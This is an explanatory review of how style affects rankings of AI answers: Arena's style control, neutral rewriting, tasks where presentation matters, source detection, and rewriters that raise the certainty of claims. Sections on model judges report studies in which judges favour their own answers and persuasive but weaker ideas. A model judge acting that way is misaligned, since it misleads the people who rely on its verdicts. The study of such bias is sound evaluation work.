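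On the French leaderboard in July 2026, turning on the adjustment moved GPT-5.3 from 47th to 1st and Mistral Medium 2508 from 2nd to 28th. Neither model was among the 38 compared with benchmarks, so that comparison doesn't show whether the biggest moves were improvements. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing the adjusted and unadjusted rankings side by side, which shows readers how much a model's position depends on the adjustment.

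Even where the coefficients do capture bias, a single average applied to every comparison may correct too much in some and too little in others. In the French votes, one standard deviation more bold text went with 39% better odds of winning when users wanted advice, but with no clear advantage in translation. Extra length mattered much more between short answers (45% better odds) than between long ones (6%).

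### What rewriting reaches and regression doesn't

Arena's regression leaves out some features that rewriting would change. It has no measure of vocabulary, although varied vocabulary was more strongly associated with winning in the French votes than bold text was. LMArena's five tone classes measure warmth but not confidence, and even those labels can reflect an answer's content as well as its tone. Its example of a negative answer scolds the user over a riddle about Sally's sisters and then gets the riddle wrong. A voter may have rejected that answer more for the mistake than for the scolding.

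Rewriting also acts before the vote, which matters if polish makes errors harder to notice. Style control, which adjusts the votes afterward, can lower the score of a model that wins votes through its layout, but a voter who believed a polished answer saying that boiling removes lead has still chosen the wrong answer. The formula treats style as adding the same amount of appeal whatever the content, so it can't show whether that voter would have noticed the error in plainer text.

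Raters who compare rewritten answers no longer judge what the model wrote. If the rewriter drops a caveat, they never see it. Adjusting the votes with a regression preserves the original answers and votes, so someone can fit a better regression if the first adjusts for length poorly. A careful rewriter does have one advantage on length, because it can check whether the extra words are padding, while the regression uses only their number.

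An experiment that showed voters the same content with randomly chosen formatting could separate the value of length and formatting from the value of what usually comes with them. LMSYS announced plans for randomized trials in 2024, and Zilinskas and colleagues were still calling for one in 2026. A simple program can remove bold type, but varying length or tone while keeping the content fixed requires a rewriter, so even people who prefer to adjust the votes would need to know how faithfully it preserves the content.

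## The case that presentation is part of the answer

Rewriting answers to remove style before the vote and applying style control afterwards both treat presentation as a source of error. This makes little sense when presentation is what the user asked for. If someone asks for a limerick about a cat falling into a bath, a plain prose version is no use to them, even if it keeps every claim in the poem.

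The strongest form of the objection is that in many tasks the neutral version is a different and worse answer, so raters who see only that version can't judge what users will receive.

The earlier model of a vote can express this if we split the appeal of style, *s*, into *u* for presentation that helps the user and *d* for presentation that only sways the rater. An ideal comparison would count content and useful presentation:

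$$P(\text{ideal rater chooses } A) = \sigma\big((c_A - c_B) + (u_A - u_B)\big)$$

Suppose A's content is better by 0.3, B's layout is more useful by 1, and A gains 0.4 from flattery. An ideal rater would choose A 33% of the time. Raters who see the original answers choose it 43% of the time, and raters who see the rewrites choose it 57% of the time. Rewriting removes the flattery, but it also removes B's useful layout, so raters choose the worse answer more often than not. Rewriting would have helped if the flattery had been stronger or the layout less useful, so the case for it depends on how *u* and *d* compare in a given task.

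### When the request sets the style

The right style often depends on who is asking. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) is a test of reward models based on this idea. For each of 1,097 questions, language models wrote four answers that differed in formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structure. A model then compared the four answers and wrote a separate request to suit each one. In one set, on the meaning of "armed robbery", a terse and highly formal answer suits a request for a precise legal definition, while a long, casual one suits a request for an explanation to give teenagers at a community safety workshop.

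If the two answers swapped places, both would be poor, even though every statement in them would still be correct. Neutral rewriting would make all four nearly identical, so even a perfect judge could do little better than the 25% expected from guessing. Style control wouldn't help either, because it has a single coefficient for length.

The best of the 24 reward models picked the intended answer from four options 49.27% of the time. These results measure how often reward models miss the style a request calls for, but not how often people do, because models wrote the requests and did most of the checking. The researchers inspected a random fifth of the data.

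Some requests specify the style of the answer. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that gather information from the web, includes a request for slides comparing three tablets as possible gifts for a newly promoted colleague. The slides should be "polished and persuasive rather than dry or overly technical", in the colours of the colleague's firm. After neutral rewriting, a rater couldn't tell an answer that followed these instructions from one that ignored them.

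### Teaching and advice

A tutor might explain fractions by cutting up a pizza and asking the pupil to guess the answer before giving it. A rewriter told to produce 50 words of flat prose would probably keep the rule for adding fractions and drop the pizza and the question. That loses something only if such examples and questions help people learn or judge.

Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026), in *It Matters How You Say It*, tested something close to this. They had 98 people judge whether each of 40 claims was true. After a first guess, participants could ask for advice, which they did 77% of the time, and then change their answer. The advice followed one of eight rhetorical patterns, including a plain statement of the key evidence. Overall accuracy rose from 56% to 72%. For four of the patterns the researchers give the size of the gain, and for a fifth they report no improvement:

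| Pattern | What the advice did | Change in accuracy | Participants' preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaffolded explanation | Reasoned step by step from the evidence | +0.2156 | Middle |
| Triggering distrust | Mixed absurd statements with the facts | +0.1772 | Not high |
| Information distortion | Left out or altered the key fact | +0.1317 | Middle |
| Alternative framing | Surrounded the key fact with side details | +0.1025 (not significant) | Highest |
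| Socratic questioning | Asked about missing evidence | No improvement | Middle |

A gain of 0.2156 means that about 22 more answers in every 100 were correct, which seems to strongly support teaching step by step. But the paper is inconsistent about which pattern helped most. One passage names scaffolded explanation, and another names the plain statement, for which it gives no figure. The averages suggest the plain statement helped most. All eight patterns together gained about 16 points, and the four with figures in the table averaged slightly less. Since Socratic questioning gained nothing, the remaining three must have averaged over 20 points, and the plain statement was the only one of them with a highly significant gain. This matters here because a neutral rewriter would produce roughly that, a plain statement of the evidence.

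The design also limits the conclusions. Each pattern always came with the same five claims, so a pattern could have produced gains because its claims were easy to correct. Because 26 of the 40 claims were false, advice that made people more suspicious in general could also have raised their accuracy without helping them tell true from false. Sabouri and colleagues describe the gains as "directional signals".

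Scaffolding isn't purely presentation, either. In one example, the claim to be tested was that the Great Wall of China contains reinforced concrete. The plain evidence was that builders used stone and packed earth to withstand small arms such as swords. The scaffolded version added that such a wall didn't need concrete's strength and probably predated modern machines. These are extra steps of reasoning, so a faithful rewriter should keep them, but a strict word limit could force the rewriter to cut them.

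Participants' preferences did not track their accuracy, which is the most awkward result for people who defend votes on presentation. Participants liked alternative framing best, and some praised it as quick and uncomplicated, but its gain in accuracy was not statistically significant. Their confidence rose under every pattern, including those that didn't make them more accurate. A layout or an explanation can therefore be a legitimate part of an answer even if raters' votes don't reliably measure how much it helps.

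### Messages to patients

"I'm sorry, that sounds frightening" may be one of the most valuable sentences in a reply to someone who has found a lump, though it would be padding in an answer about tap water. A rewriter that removes greetings and expressions of sympathy would make a considerate doctor and a brusque one sound alike.

Comparisons of physicians with chatbots suggest that readers value such features, but don't isolate their effect. In a 2023 study by Ayers and colleagues (summarized in the medical digest NEJM Clinician), physicians compared answers to about 200 questions from a Reddit medical forum without knowing who had written each answer. They preferred ChatGPT's answer to the volunteer physician's almost 80% of the time, and ChatGPT's answers were more than three times as long. *Assessment of Physician Preferences for Large Language Model–Generated Responses Across Geographic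 Regions* (2026) reports a similar survey, in which 52 physicians ranked answers to questions from the same forum. GPT-4's answer beat the physician's in 118 of 150 comparisons. The researchers in both studies left the answers at their original lengths.

The extra words contained both style and content. *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?* repeated the 2023 comparison using members of the public as raters, and they also rated the chatbot's answers higher. The researchers then coded the content of the answers. They found that the chatbot's answers had a clearer structure and contained more validation of the patient's feelings and more praise for seeking help, but also more emotional and biomedical information. A rater might reasonably prefer a longer answer for any of these reasons.

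Length is hard to neutralize because cutting a 180-word answer to 50 words, the length of a typical volunteer's reply, would delete much of its information along with the sympathy. The difference in length also makes the comparisons weaker evidence about doctors, because a volunteer answering strangers on Reddit may write much less than they would to a patient.

Longer answers don't always score higher. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, physicians outperformed ChatGPT in answering questions about medicines, with a median of 77 words against the chatbot's 186. But the comparison wasn't blind in practice, because three evaluators with different levels of expertise identified the chatbot's answers as AI-written in 98.6% to 100% of cases. Rewriting could make the source harder to identify, which matters because beliefs about who wrote an answer can affect its score. In the study of empathy,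 people gave higher empathy ratings to answers they believed a physician had written, regardless of who had written them.

### Slides, business documents and code

The most detailed comments on presentation come from professionals judging work in their own field. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's test of AI models on tasks from 44 occupations, such as preparing slides, spreadsheets and reports. For 220 of these tasks, experts compared unlabelled work from models and people and explained their choices. The researchers grouped the explanations by reason.

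GPT-5 excelled at accuracy but lost to human professionals mainly because of formatting errors. Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 lost most often because they didn't follow instructions. Claude Opus 4.1 did best overall, winning or tying 47.6% of its comparisons with human work, and excelled at document formatting and slide layout.

Over half of GPT-5's PDFs contained stray black squares, and 86% of its PowerPoint files had what the researchers called egregious formatting errors. The researchers wrote a prompt that told the model to turn its documents into images and inspect them before submitting. The black squares disappeared, the share of PowerPoint files with egregious errors fell to 64%, and the model's win rate rose by 5 percentage points. Some of that gain may have come from other parts of the prompt, which also asked the model to check for correctness and be less wordy.

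If a report contained black squares, an employee would have to fix them before sending it to a client. A rewriter that moved the text into a clean document would remove them without the raters knowing, so the raters would credit the model for work it hadn't done. Converting files to text could also change which model wins. Claude led on PDFs, spreadsheets and slides, and GPT-5 led on pure text. The researchers warn that the text tasks came from different kinds of work, so the difference may not be due to format alone.

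*Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026) reports this problem in ranking documents by quality. For Word files, a model judge could compare the text. For spreadsheets, the extracted text rarely conveyed how layout, formulas and multiple sheets worked together, and the judge's rankings were inconsistent. Text was inadequate for slides too, but showing the judge pictures of them let colour schemes and the content of images affect its choices. People selected the spreadsheets and slides instead. These results support the view that some quality exists only in the original file, but they also suggest that seeing the original invites the superficial preferences that rewriting is meant to prevent.

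*SlideLab* (2026) leaves the same ambiguity with human raters. For each of 30 research papers, annotators saw four anonymous slide decks and chose the one they would use at a real conference. They chose the deck from *SlideLab*'s own system 23 times and the one from Kimi Slides 7 times. They often criticized a third system, Manus, for text-heavy slides without supporting images, a complaint that would make no sense if they had seen only plain text. Kimi Slides drew the fewest comments about factual errors but still lost most of the time, often because its slides were overcrowded and had overlapping elements. The annotators may have been right, since an audience can't read overlapping text, but their choices don't show how much accuracy they gave up for a cleaner deck.

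Code has a presentation too. Two programs can give identical results even if one has clear names and a sensible structure and the other is disorganized and hard to change. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four open-source maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written changes and said whether they would accept them. They would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the automatic tests, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*.

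The maintainers could reject a change for poor code quality, for not doing its job, or for breaking something else, so readability explains only part of the gap. Their judgments were also noisy. They approved only 68% of 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted, and METR scaled the AI results against that figure. Still, a rewriter that tidied every program before review would hide one of the reasons maintainers give for refusing code.

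### Where a warning stands

Suppose two answers explain how to clean a bathroom with bleach. One opens with a warning in bold never to mix bleach with an acidic cleaner, because the mixture gives off chlorine gas. The other mentions this after the last step. A neutral rewriter that turns each answer into a paragraph with cautions at the end keeps every claim but removes a difference that matters to someone who follows the steps while reading.

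This example is an argument, not experimental evidence, and a better prompt would answer part of it. The order is part of the content, as it is in the steps for shutting off a gas supply, so the rewriter should preserve it. Bold type is harder to classify because it adds no claim but helps a hurried reader notice the warning. A rule against all bold type would remove this useful kind along with the decorative kind.

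### The reply: judge each answer twice

Supporters of rewriting can accept most of these examples and still keep the method if raters judge content on the rewritten text and presentation on the original. Raters would then see the limerick's rhymes when judging its presentation, and would judge the content of a polished but false answer about lead without seeing the polish.

Some benchmarks already score presentation and content separately. *PresentBench* (2026), a test of slide generation, has one set of checks that can be done without the source material, covering features such as layout, visual clutter and readable font sizes. Another set compares the slides with that material to see whether they are complete, correct and faithful.

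Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AA-Briefcase* (2026) applies a similar division to the kind of professional work that GDPval covers. The benchmark's 91 tasks are set in multi-week business projects. Each piece of work is marked pass or fail on a list of factual and practical requirements, then compared with another model's work, once on quality of analysis and once on presentation. The grading is designed this way partly to expose work that looks polished but is wrong. At launch in June 2026, Claude Fable 5 led on the requirements and on analysis, while Claude Opus 4.8 tied for the lead on presentation. Even Claude Fable 5 met every requirement on only 3% of tasks.

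According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the judges in AA-Briefcase are language models. They answer both comparison questions from the files as submitted, so an attractive layout can still influence their verdict on analysis. In the early experiment by Wu and Aji, separate questions helped model judges but not crowd workers. Separate scores may also be less independent than they look. In *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)*, assessors rated replies to medical questions on ten qualities, and replies from physicians on Reddit scored lower than the chatbots' on nine. The physicians' replies may have been worse in nine ways, or one overall impression may have affected most of the scores. Showing assessors a neutral text when they answer the content question would help to distinguish these explanations.

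The second judgment is expensive when the raters are experts. For GDPval, Patwardhan and colleagues estimate that an expert's first review of a model's work on a task took 109 minutes, worth $86 in wages. They collected nine comparisons per task for each model, or 1,980 over the 220 tasks. At $86 each, that comes to about $170,000 per model, and a second round could cost nearly as much again. Using the same experts would save reading time, but they would have to judge the rewritten text first so that they hadn't already seen the original's presentation. The rewriting, and checks that it kept the content, would add to the cost.

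Producing a single ranking also requires combining the two scores. Suppose model A wins 55% of the content comparisons against model B but only 42.5% of the presentation comparisons. A leads by 10 points on content, and B leads by 15 on presentation, so A ranks higher only if content counts for more than 60% of the total. When raters vote on the original answers, each rater sets this weight without having to state it, but with two scores the organizers must choose and defend it. The choice can matter at the top of a ranking. On the combined leaderboard for Artificial Analysis' *AA-Briefcase v1.1* in December 2026, Claude Sonnet 5.5 had 1811 points and Claude Opus 5.5 had 1796, a gap small enough that different weights might reverse the order.

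Finally, some quality depends on how well the presentation fits the content. A well-designed financial report can put a small success on the first page and a large loss on the nineteenth. A rater who sees only neutral text may find both facts and see no problem, and a rater who is asked whether the report looks professional may say yes. To catch the problem, the second rater has to understand the content well enough to judge whether the layout draws attention to what matters. A poem or a joke has hardly any content that can be judged separately from its presentation.

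### A rule for sorting tasks

These costs are worth paying only for some tasks. Researchers can sort requests by imagining that the user receives the neutral version instead of the original:

| If the user got the neutral version | Role of style | Example | What raters should judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| It would serve them equally well | Irrelevant | Does boiling tap water remove lead? | The rewritten answers |
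| It would hold the same information but be harder or riskier to use | Helps the reader use the content | Give me steps for cleaning a bathroom safely with bleach | Content on the rewritten answers, presentation on the originals |
| It would fail to meet the request | The thing requested | Write a limerick about a cat in a bath | The original answers |

The rule applies to each request, so requests about the same subject can belong in different rows. A question about armed robbery belongs in the first row if the user wants to settle a quiz answer, and in the second if the user has to explain the term to teenagers. A request for a short story about a robbery belongs in the third.

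Researchers should sort the requests before they see any answers, or they could move a task to whichever row favours the model they expect to win. Borderline cases can go in the second row, where the original remains available. If researchers can't afford two judgments, the choice between the original and the rewritten text depends on which mistake would be worse. For medical facts, the worse mistake is probably rewarding a polished error, which favours the rewritten text. For a client presentation, an unreadable slide may be just as damaging as a wrong figure, and raters need the original to notice that a slide is unreadable.

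## Does rewriting remove preferences driven by style?

Neutral rewriting has removed the influence of style if raters who see only the rewritten answers can't tell where each one came from, and if their choices don't depend on how the originals looked. The study of research ideas from people and AI tested only the first condition. Experts in that study guessed the source at chance level.

In *Too Good to Be Real?* (2026), 100 annotators compared AI answers with real answers from an online platform. They thought the AI answer looked less human in 93.3% of comparisons, yet they preferred it in 60.4%. People often chose answers they suspected came from AI, so hiding the source might not have changed many votes. However, the annotators made both judgments in the same interface, so one judgment may have influenced the other.

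The second condition is difficult to test on ordinary answers, because raters may still prefer the longer ones for their content after rewriting. Pairs that differ only in style allow a cleaner test: after rewriting, raters should choose each version about half the time. When answers differ in content, raters should still notice, since a rewriter that turned every answer into the same sentence would meet both conditions but be useless.

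### Guessing the source of a rewritten answer

Software can often identify the source even after a thorough rewrite. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, trained a classifier to tell which of five chatbots had written an answer. They gave it 10,000 answers from each chatbot, then repeated the training and the test on rewritten versions:

| Text the classifier saw | Correct guesses |
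|---|---|
| Original answers | 97.1% |
| Paraphrases | 91.4% |
| Translations into Chinese | 91.8% |
| One-paragraph summaries | 58.1% |
| Random guessing | 20% |

Paraphrasing replaces most of an answer's wording, but it barely reduced this classifier's ability to identify the source. Controlling the format didn't help much either. When Sun and colleagues asked four smaller models to write in plain text without lists or bold type, a classifier's accuracy at identifying the model fell from 96.3% to 91.4%.

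Raters don't study thousands of labelled examples first, so a model that guesses without being trained on the task is a closer comparison. In *The Impact of Editorial Intervention on Detecting Native Language Traces*, Uluslu, Gales and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o to guess the writer's native language for each of 450 English essays. It chose from nine languages and "other", so random guessing would have been right about 10% of the time. GPT-4o was right for 88.9% of the original essays, 84.2% after a program made minimal corrections, 64.9% after a language model corrected the grammar more freely, and 28.7% after a full paraphrase. Heavier rewriting made the native language much harder to guess, although guessing it is a different task from recognizing which chatbot wrote an answer.

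The remaining clues are often in a text's content and line of argument. Uluslu and colleagues suggest that personal anecdotes and descriptions of cultural practices are hard for a rewriter to neutralize. When Sun and colleagues had a language model describe the differences between chatbots, it described ChatGPT's answers as giving background and detailed explanations, and Claude's as keeping to essential points. A rewriter can give both the same tone, but unless it cuts or adds material, one will still contain more explanation than the other.

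Zou, Ansari and colleagues (2026), in *Who Wrote It Is Not Enough*, looked for such clues in peer reviews of scientific papers. They trained a detector to predict whether the point made in a sentence came from a person, a model or both. They then used GPT-4o to reduce the AI-written test sentences to short, plain statements. The detector's F1 score, a measure of accuracy on which 100 is perfect, fell from 92–94 to 66–68. Some of the remaining accuracy may have come from style, because the researchers left the human-written sentences unchanged.

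GPT-4o also classified what each point was based on. People drew on knowledge from outside the paper in 28.0% of their points, compared with 2.7% for AI. Points that would fit almost any paper in the field made up 44.5% of the AI's points and 18.0% of people's. Someone who knows this pattern can make a reasonable guess at whether a person or an AI made a point from a single sentence written in a neutral style.

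In the tap-water example, answer A still gives a verdict and recommends a filter after rewriting, while answer B still gives instructions for boiling. A rater who knows that one chatbot turns every question into a set of instructions could recognize answer B as that chatbot's. The order of the points could also reveal the source if one chatbot always opens with its verdict and another gives its reasons first.

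A perfect rewriter would fail a strict source-guessing test, because it has to keep the points, the evidence and the type of argument, which can all give clues to the source. Summarizing hid the source better than paraphrasing in Sun and colleagues' tests, but a summary also leaves material out. Researchers who demand that nobody can guess the source may end up with a rewriter that deletes what raters are supposed to judge. A more sensible aim is that typical raters can't guess the source better than chance from wording and layout alone, even if the content still gives clues.

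### Model judges that prefer their own answers

Model judges tend to favour answers they wrote, a bias called self-preference. Part of this bias seems to depend on the judge recognizing its own style, which makes it a useful test of rewriting.

In *Beyond the Surface*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this by rewriting both answers in each comparison. A judge may choose its own answer because it is better, not because of bias, so they measured self-preference by taking how often a judge chose its own answers and subtracting how often a panel of other models chose those same answers. If the judge picks its own answers 60% of the time and the panel picks them 50% of the time, the self-preference is 10 percentage points. The panel was a reasonable but imperfect standard, agreeing with human annotators on 74 of 100 questions.

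DeepSeek-V3 then rewrote both answers in an "attractive" or "humorous" style. Because it was the rewriter, the researchers removed it from the panel. These are the figures they give for four model judges:

| Model judge | Shared style | Self-preference before | Self-preference after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Attractive | 18.7% | 7.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Attractive | 3.3% | 1.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Humorous | 8.4% | 5.9% |
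| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | Humorous | 2.0% | 1.2% |

Self-preference fell for all four judges but didn't disappear for any of them. Llama-3.1-8B had a substantial drop of 11.5 points, which over 500 questions is about 58 fewer excess choices of its own answers. The drop for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct amounts to only four questions, which could easily be chance.

Neither shared style was neutral, so the experiment shows what happens when answers share a style, whatever that style is. Chen and colleagues suspect that the remaining bias comes partly from content. To check that the rewriter had preserved the content, they compared numerical representations of one model's answers before and after rewriting and found that the two sets largely overlapped. That check would probably miss a small but important change, such as a dropped hedge.

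In *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, Mahbub and Feng (2026) got opposite results from light and heavy rewriting. They gave model judges a long passage, a multiple-choice question and two answers to compare, each with an explanation. Only one answer was correct, which let them identify harmful self-preference, where a judge chooses its own wrong answer over a correct one. They showed each pair in both orders and discarded cases where the judge's choice changed with the order.

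For the light rewrite, another model replaced two words in the judge's own answer with synonyms. This made judges worse at recognizing their own answers and better at rejecting the wrong ones. Mistral Small's accuracy when its own answer was wrong rose from 26.8% to 33.5%, and three judges added to the study later each gained just over 3 points. The synonyms didn't seem to make the answers worse, since 30 people compared 500 of the edited answers with the originals and found no difference in quality.

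For the heavy rewrite, the judge paraphrased the competing answer so that both answers would be in its own style. The judges became better at picking out their own answers and chose their own wrong answers more often, although Mahbub and Feng had expected the rewrite to reduce self-preference further. They think that a judge without stylistic clues relies on which answer it agrees with, so the same error that led it to write a wrong answer also leads it to choose that answer.

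Another of their tests suggests that style and belief both matter. They swapped the explanations, pairing the wrong answer the judge had chosen with the competitor's explanation and the correct answer with an explanation in the judge's own words. The three stronger judges became more likely to choose the correct answer, so familiar writing could outweigh their earlier opinion. The two weaker judges became less likely to choose it.

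These results don't show that heavy neutral rewriting backfires, because the judge rewrote only its competitor's answer and the paraphrase may have made the correct answer less clear. Mahbub and Feng say that changing both explanations remains untested. Chen and colleagues came closer to neutral rewriting by having an outside model rewrite both answers, and found less self-preference. The two studies support using a rewriter that isn't also the judge. They also suggest a limit that could apply to people, since a rater who already believes that boiling removes lead can agree with answer B however plainly it is written.

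### Scientific ideas and student mathematics

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Style Wins, Substance Loses*, measured how strongly style affects model judges when the content should be the same. They had DeepSeek-V3 write variants of 600 ideas from scientific papers. Some variants changed only the style, for example by making the idea sound more confident or visionary. Others changed the substance by adding useful information, removing support or introducing a logical flaw.

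Four general-purpose model judges scored the variants. On average, restyling an idea changed its score by 0.566 points compared with a simple paraphrase. Clarity scores changed most, by 1.185 points, which may be partly legitimate because wording affects clarity. The judges scored the version with better substance higher in only 50.4% of pairs, which is slightly better than chance because ties counted as failures. When a weak idea was written persuasively and a strong one plainly, the strong idea scored higher 55.4% of the time.

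Asking the judges to consider the influence of style hardly helped. The average effect of style was 0.581 points, slightly more than without the instruction. Ji and colleagues did better with a separate model that labelled the style of each idea and warned the judge about it. The judges then recognized better substance in more of the pairs, 75.9%, but the effect of style fell only to 0.501 points. This method leaves the text unchanged, and the researchers didn't test whether rewriting the persuasive ideas in plain language would have worked better.

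Their results also show that a small style effect isn't enough to make a model a good judge of ideas. In one setting, a model specialized in reviewing papers had a style effect of only 0.078 points, but it never scored the better idea higher because it gave nearly all ideas the same score.

In *RealMath-Eval*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026) investigated whether untidy presentation explained why model judges grade students' mathematics poorly. Gemini 3 Pro's score differed from the expert's by at least two points for 28.7% of high-school students' answers, but for only 12.8% of AI models' answers. People could grade the students' answers fairly consistently: when a second person graded 50 of them, 82% of the scores matched the first expert's exactly.

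The researchers took 72 of the judge's worst failures and had the students' answers rewritten in a standard format. The judge was still at least two points off on 64, or 88.9%, and matched the expert's score on two. The eight improvements may overstate the effect of style, because the researchers had selected cases that went badly the first time, and some might have improved if the judge had graded the same text again.

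Most of these failures therefore seem to have come from the reasoning and how the judge marked it. In a review of 64 large disagreements, the most common problem was that the judge gave partial credit after a calculation error when the expert's marking scheme didn't allow it. Tidier writing wouldn't change the marking scheme. Mao and colleagues also measured how predictable the steps in students' mistakes were to a language model. On a scale from 0 to 1, predictability was 0.110 before rewriting and 0.060 afterwards, compared with 0.327 for mistakes in AI answers. The rewrite standardized the students' wording without making their reasoning resemble a model's.

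This test shows that a judge can make errors that look like a reaction to style but have another cause. If a judge favours AI answers over human ones, rewriting may therefore not remove the preference. The test used scores for single answers, so it doesn't show how rewriting would affect a choice between two.

### What the rewriter adds

A rewriter replaces the original styles with its own, which can suit some answers better than others. In *ARB* (2026), a test set for AI-text detectors, language models rewrote both human and AI texts. They shortened the human texts by about 20% and the AI texts by about 11%. They also changed the wording of the human texts more (an edit distance of 0.602, compared with 0.348 for the AI texts) and preserved their meaning less closely (a similarity score of 0.886, compared with 0.949).

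*Learn-to-Distance* (2026) proves that, under certain assumptions, rewriting by a model changes human text more than AI text on average. The proof assumes that AI writing occupies a narrow region within the wider range of human writing, and that rewriting moves a text into that region. AI text is already there, so human text usually has further to move.

A rewriter could also edit one AI model's answers less than another's. *A Comprehensive Dataset for Human vs. AI Generated Text Detection* (2025) describes a detection method based on the hypothesis that a model edits its own writing even less than another model's. This concern applied to GPT-4.1 when it rewrote ideas from AI teams it had belonged to. Lighter editing could help a model by preserving its caveats, or hurt it by leaving in more of its padding. A rewriter from a third company would avoid the most obvious conflict, though its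 style may still be closer to one candidate's.

A model judge may also favour text that is familiar to it. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness or Fluency?*, gave a model judge pairs of answers in different languages and measured how unpredictable each text was to the judge. The judge tended to choose the more predictable answer, but the correlation between unpredictability and preference was only about −0.3 to −0.4, so predictability accounted for roughly 9% to 16% of the variation in its preferences. A rewriter from the judge's own model family might make all the answers more familiar to the judge, but this would help one candidate only if it affected some answers more than others.

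Even when a rewriter gives every answer the same style, the choice of style can affect the result. Ji and colleagues ranked all 600 ideas in plain form, then ranked them again with every idea in another shared style. The top 5 changed by 4.6% and the top 30 by 15.9%, or about five ideas. Inconsistent scoring may explain some of the changes. Small changes in content may explain others, since human checkers found that 92.5% of a sample of style-only rewrites had kept the scientific substance. Still, researchers who publish a ranking based on one neutral style should check whether another would give the same winners.

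### Evidence from human raters

No published study appears to have measured how much neutral rewriting reduces style-driven preferences in human raters. The reductions in self-preference and the persistent errors in grading mathematics were found in studies of model judges. People may react differently, partly because they have no answers of their own to recognize.

The closest evidence from people is on how strong the preference was before any rewriting. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), two people compared 30 pairs of answers in which one used Markdown, the code for headings, lists and bold type. They chose the formatted answer in 57% of their 60 verdicts. Four of five model judges chose it 17 to 40 percentage points more often than the people did. The fifth, GPT-4o, chose it about as often as the people did, and its preference may have reflected a real advantage in readability.

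With only 60 verdicts, people with no preference could easily produce a result of 57%. But the gap between people and most of the model judges is consistent with Bharadwaj and colleagues' tests on controlled pairs, in which most kinds of exaggerated style swayed people less than models. If human preferences for formatting are this weak, rewriting has less bias to remove but is just as likely to damage the content. The benefit would also be hard to detect. Researchers would need roughly 800 votes on the original answers and another 800 on the rewritten ones to have an 80% chance of confirming a fall from 57% to 50%.

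## What rewriting changes or loses in the content

A neutral rewrite can read well and still misreport the original answer. The rewriter may state a claim more confidently than the writer did, replace a false claim with a true one, or drop or invent material to reach a target length. In the model of a vote, these errors matter most when they affect some kinds of answers more than others, such as hedged answers more than confident ones, or wrong answers more than right ones.

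### Claims that become more certain

Certainty distortion is a change in how confidently a text expresses a claim after someone, or a model, rewrites it. Belem and colleagues define it by comparing the two texts. If *c* is the certainty that a text expresses, on a scale from 0 to 1, the change is

$$\delta = c(\text{rewrite}) - c(\text{original})$$

A positive δ means the rewrite is more confident. The distortion rate is the share of rewrites for which δ isn't zero, so a slight change counts as much as a large one.

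Because *c* is hard to measure for a single text, the researchers estimated the change directly. They showed GPT-5.4 mini the original and the rewrite, unlabeled, and asked which stated the main finding with more certainty. The model answered on a five-point scale, once in each order, and they counted contradictory answers as a tie.

To validate this model judge, 129 people made the same judgment on 240 pairs. They agreed only weakly about whether the certainty of a claim had changed, at about 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The model's verdicts correlated with the human consensus at 0.47, compared with 0.34 for the average annotator, so the model is at least as good at this judgment as a single human reader.

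Five language models then rewrote 397 scientific findings and 800 sentences from radiology reports, each one sentence long. These are the shares of rewrites in which the certainty changed:

| Rewriter | Finding, paraphrased | Finding, rewritten as news | Radiology, paraphrased | Radiology, simplified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.5% | 44.3% | 25.8% | 12.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1% | 74.8% | 29.1% | 20.1% |
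| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2% | 75.3% | 24.3% | 26.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1% | 57.7% | 31.1% | 18.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0% | 69.3% | 38.3% | 26.0% |

Paraphrasing, the task closest to neutral rewriting, changed the certainty of 37.5% to 64% of the scientific findings. Rewriting them as news changed more. Claude and Gemini in particular adopted habits of science journalism, including strong verbs such as "discovered". The choice of shared style can affect content because some styles are more assertive than others.

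Most of the models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-5.4 nano raised and lowered it about equally often in the scientific findings, and Llama lowered it more often in the radiology reports. Hedged claims were the most likely to change. Every model except GPT-5.4 nano raised the certainty of 50% to 75% of the least certain findings and lowered the certainty of 20% to 50% of the most certain ones.

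Rewriting answers into a neutral style can make cautious and confident answers more alike. Suppose one answer says that a supplement may help and another says that it does. A rater who knows that the evidence is thin should prefer the first, but rewriting can remove the difference between them.

Human readers see a similar convergence in AI-assisted writing. For the main study in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, by Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), 1,501 British adults wrote paragraphs giving their political opinions and also received AI versions they could edit. Readers who didn't know which version they were reading rated the writers 7.8 points more confident, on a 100-point scale, when the text was AI-assisted. Writers who had seemed unconfident in their own words gained 18.3 points, while those who had already seemed confident gained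 2.6.

These figures include cases in which the AI had only a numerical rating or a few bullet points. Readers' impressions of the writer shifted less when the AI rewrote a full paragraph, but they still moved by an average of 4.8 points across 20 traits, compared with 10.5 when it had only a rating.

Repeated rewriting can add to the distortion. Belem and colleagues found that Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of the radiology sentences after one paraphrase and 40% after five. For scientific findings, most of the change happened in the first paraphrase. Larger models didn't reliably do better. Claude Opus 4.7 changed the certainty of 27.4% of radiology sentences when paraphrasing, only slightly fewer than the much smaller Haiku did. GPT-5.4 mini had the lowest rate, 11.1%, but it was also the judge.

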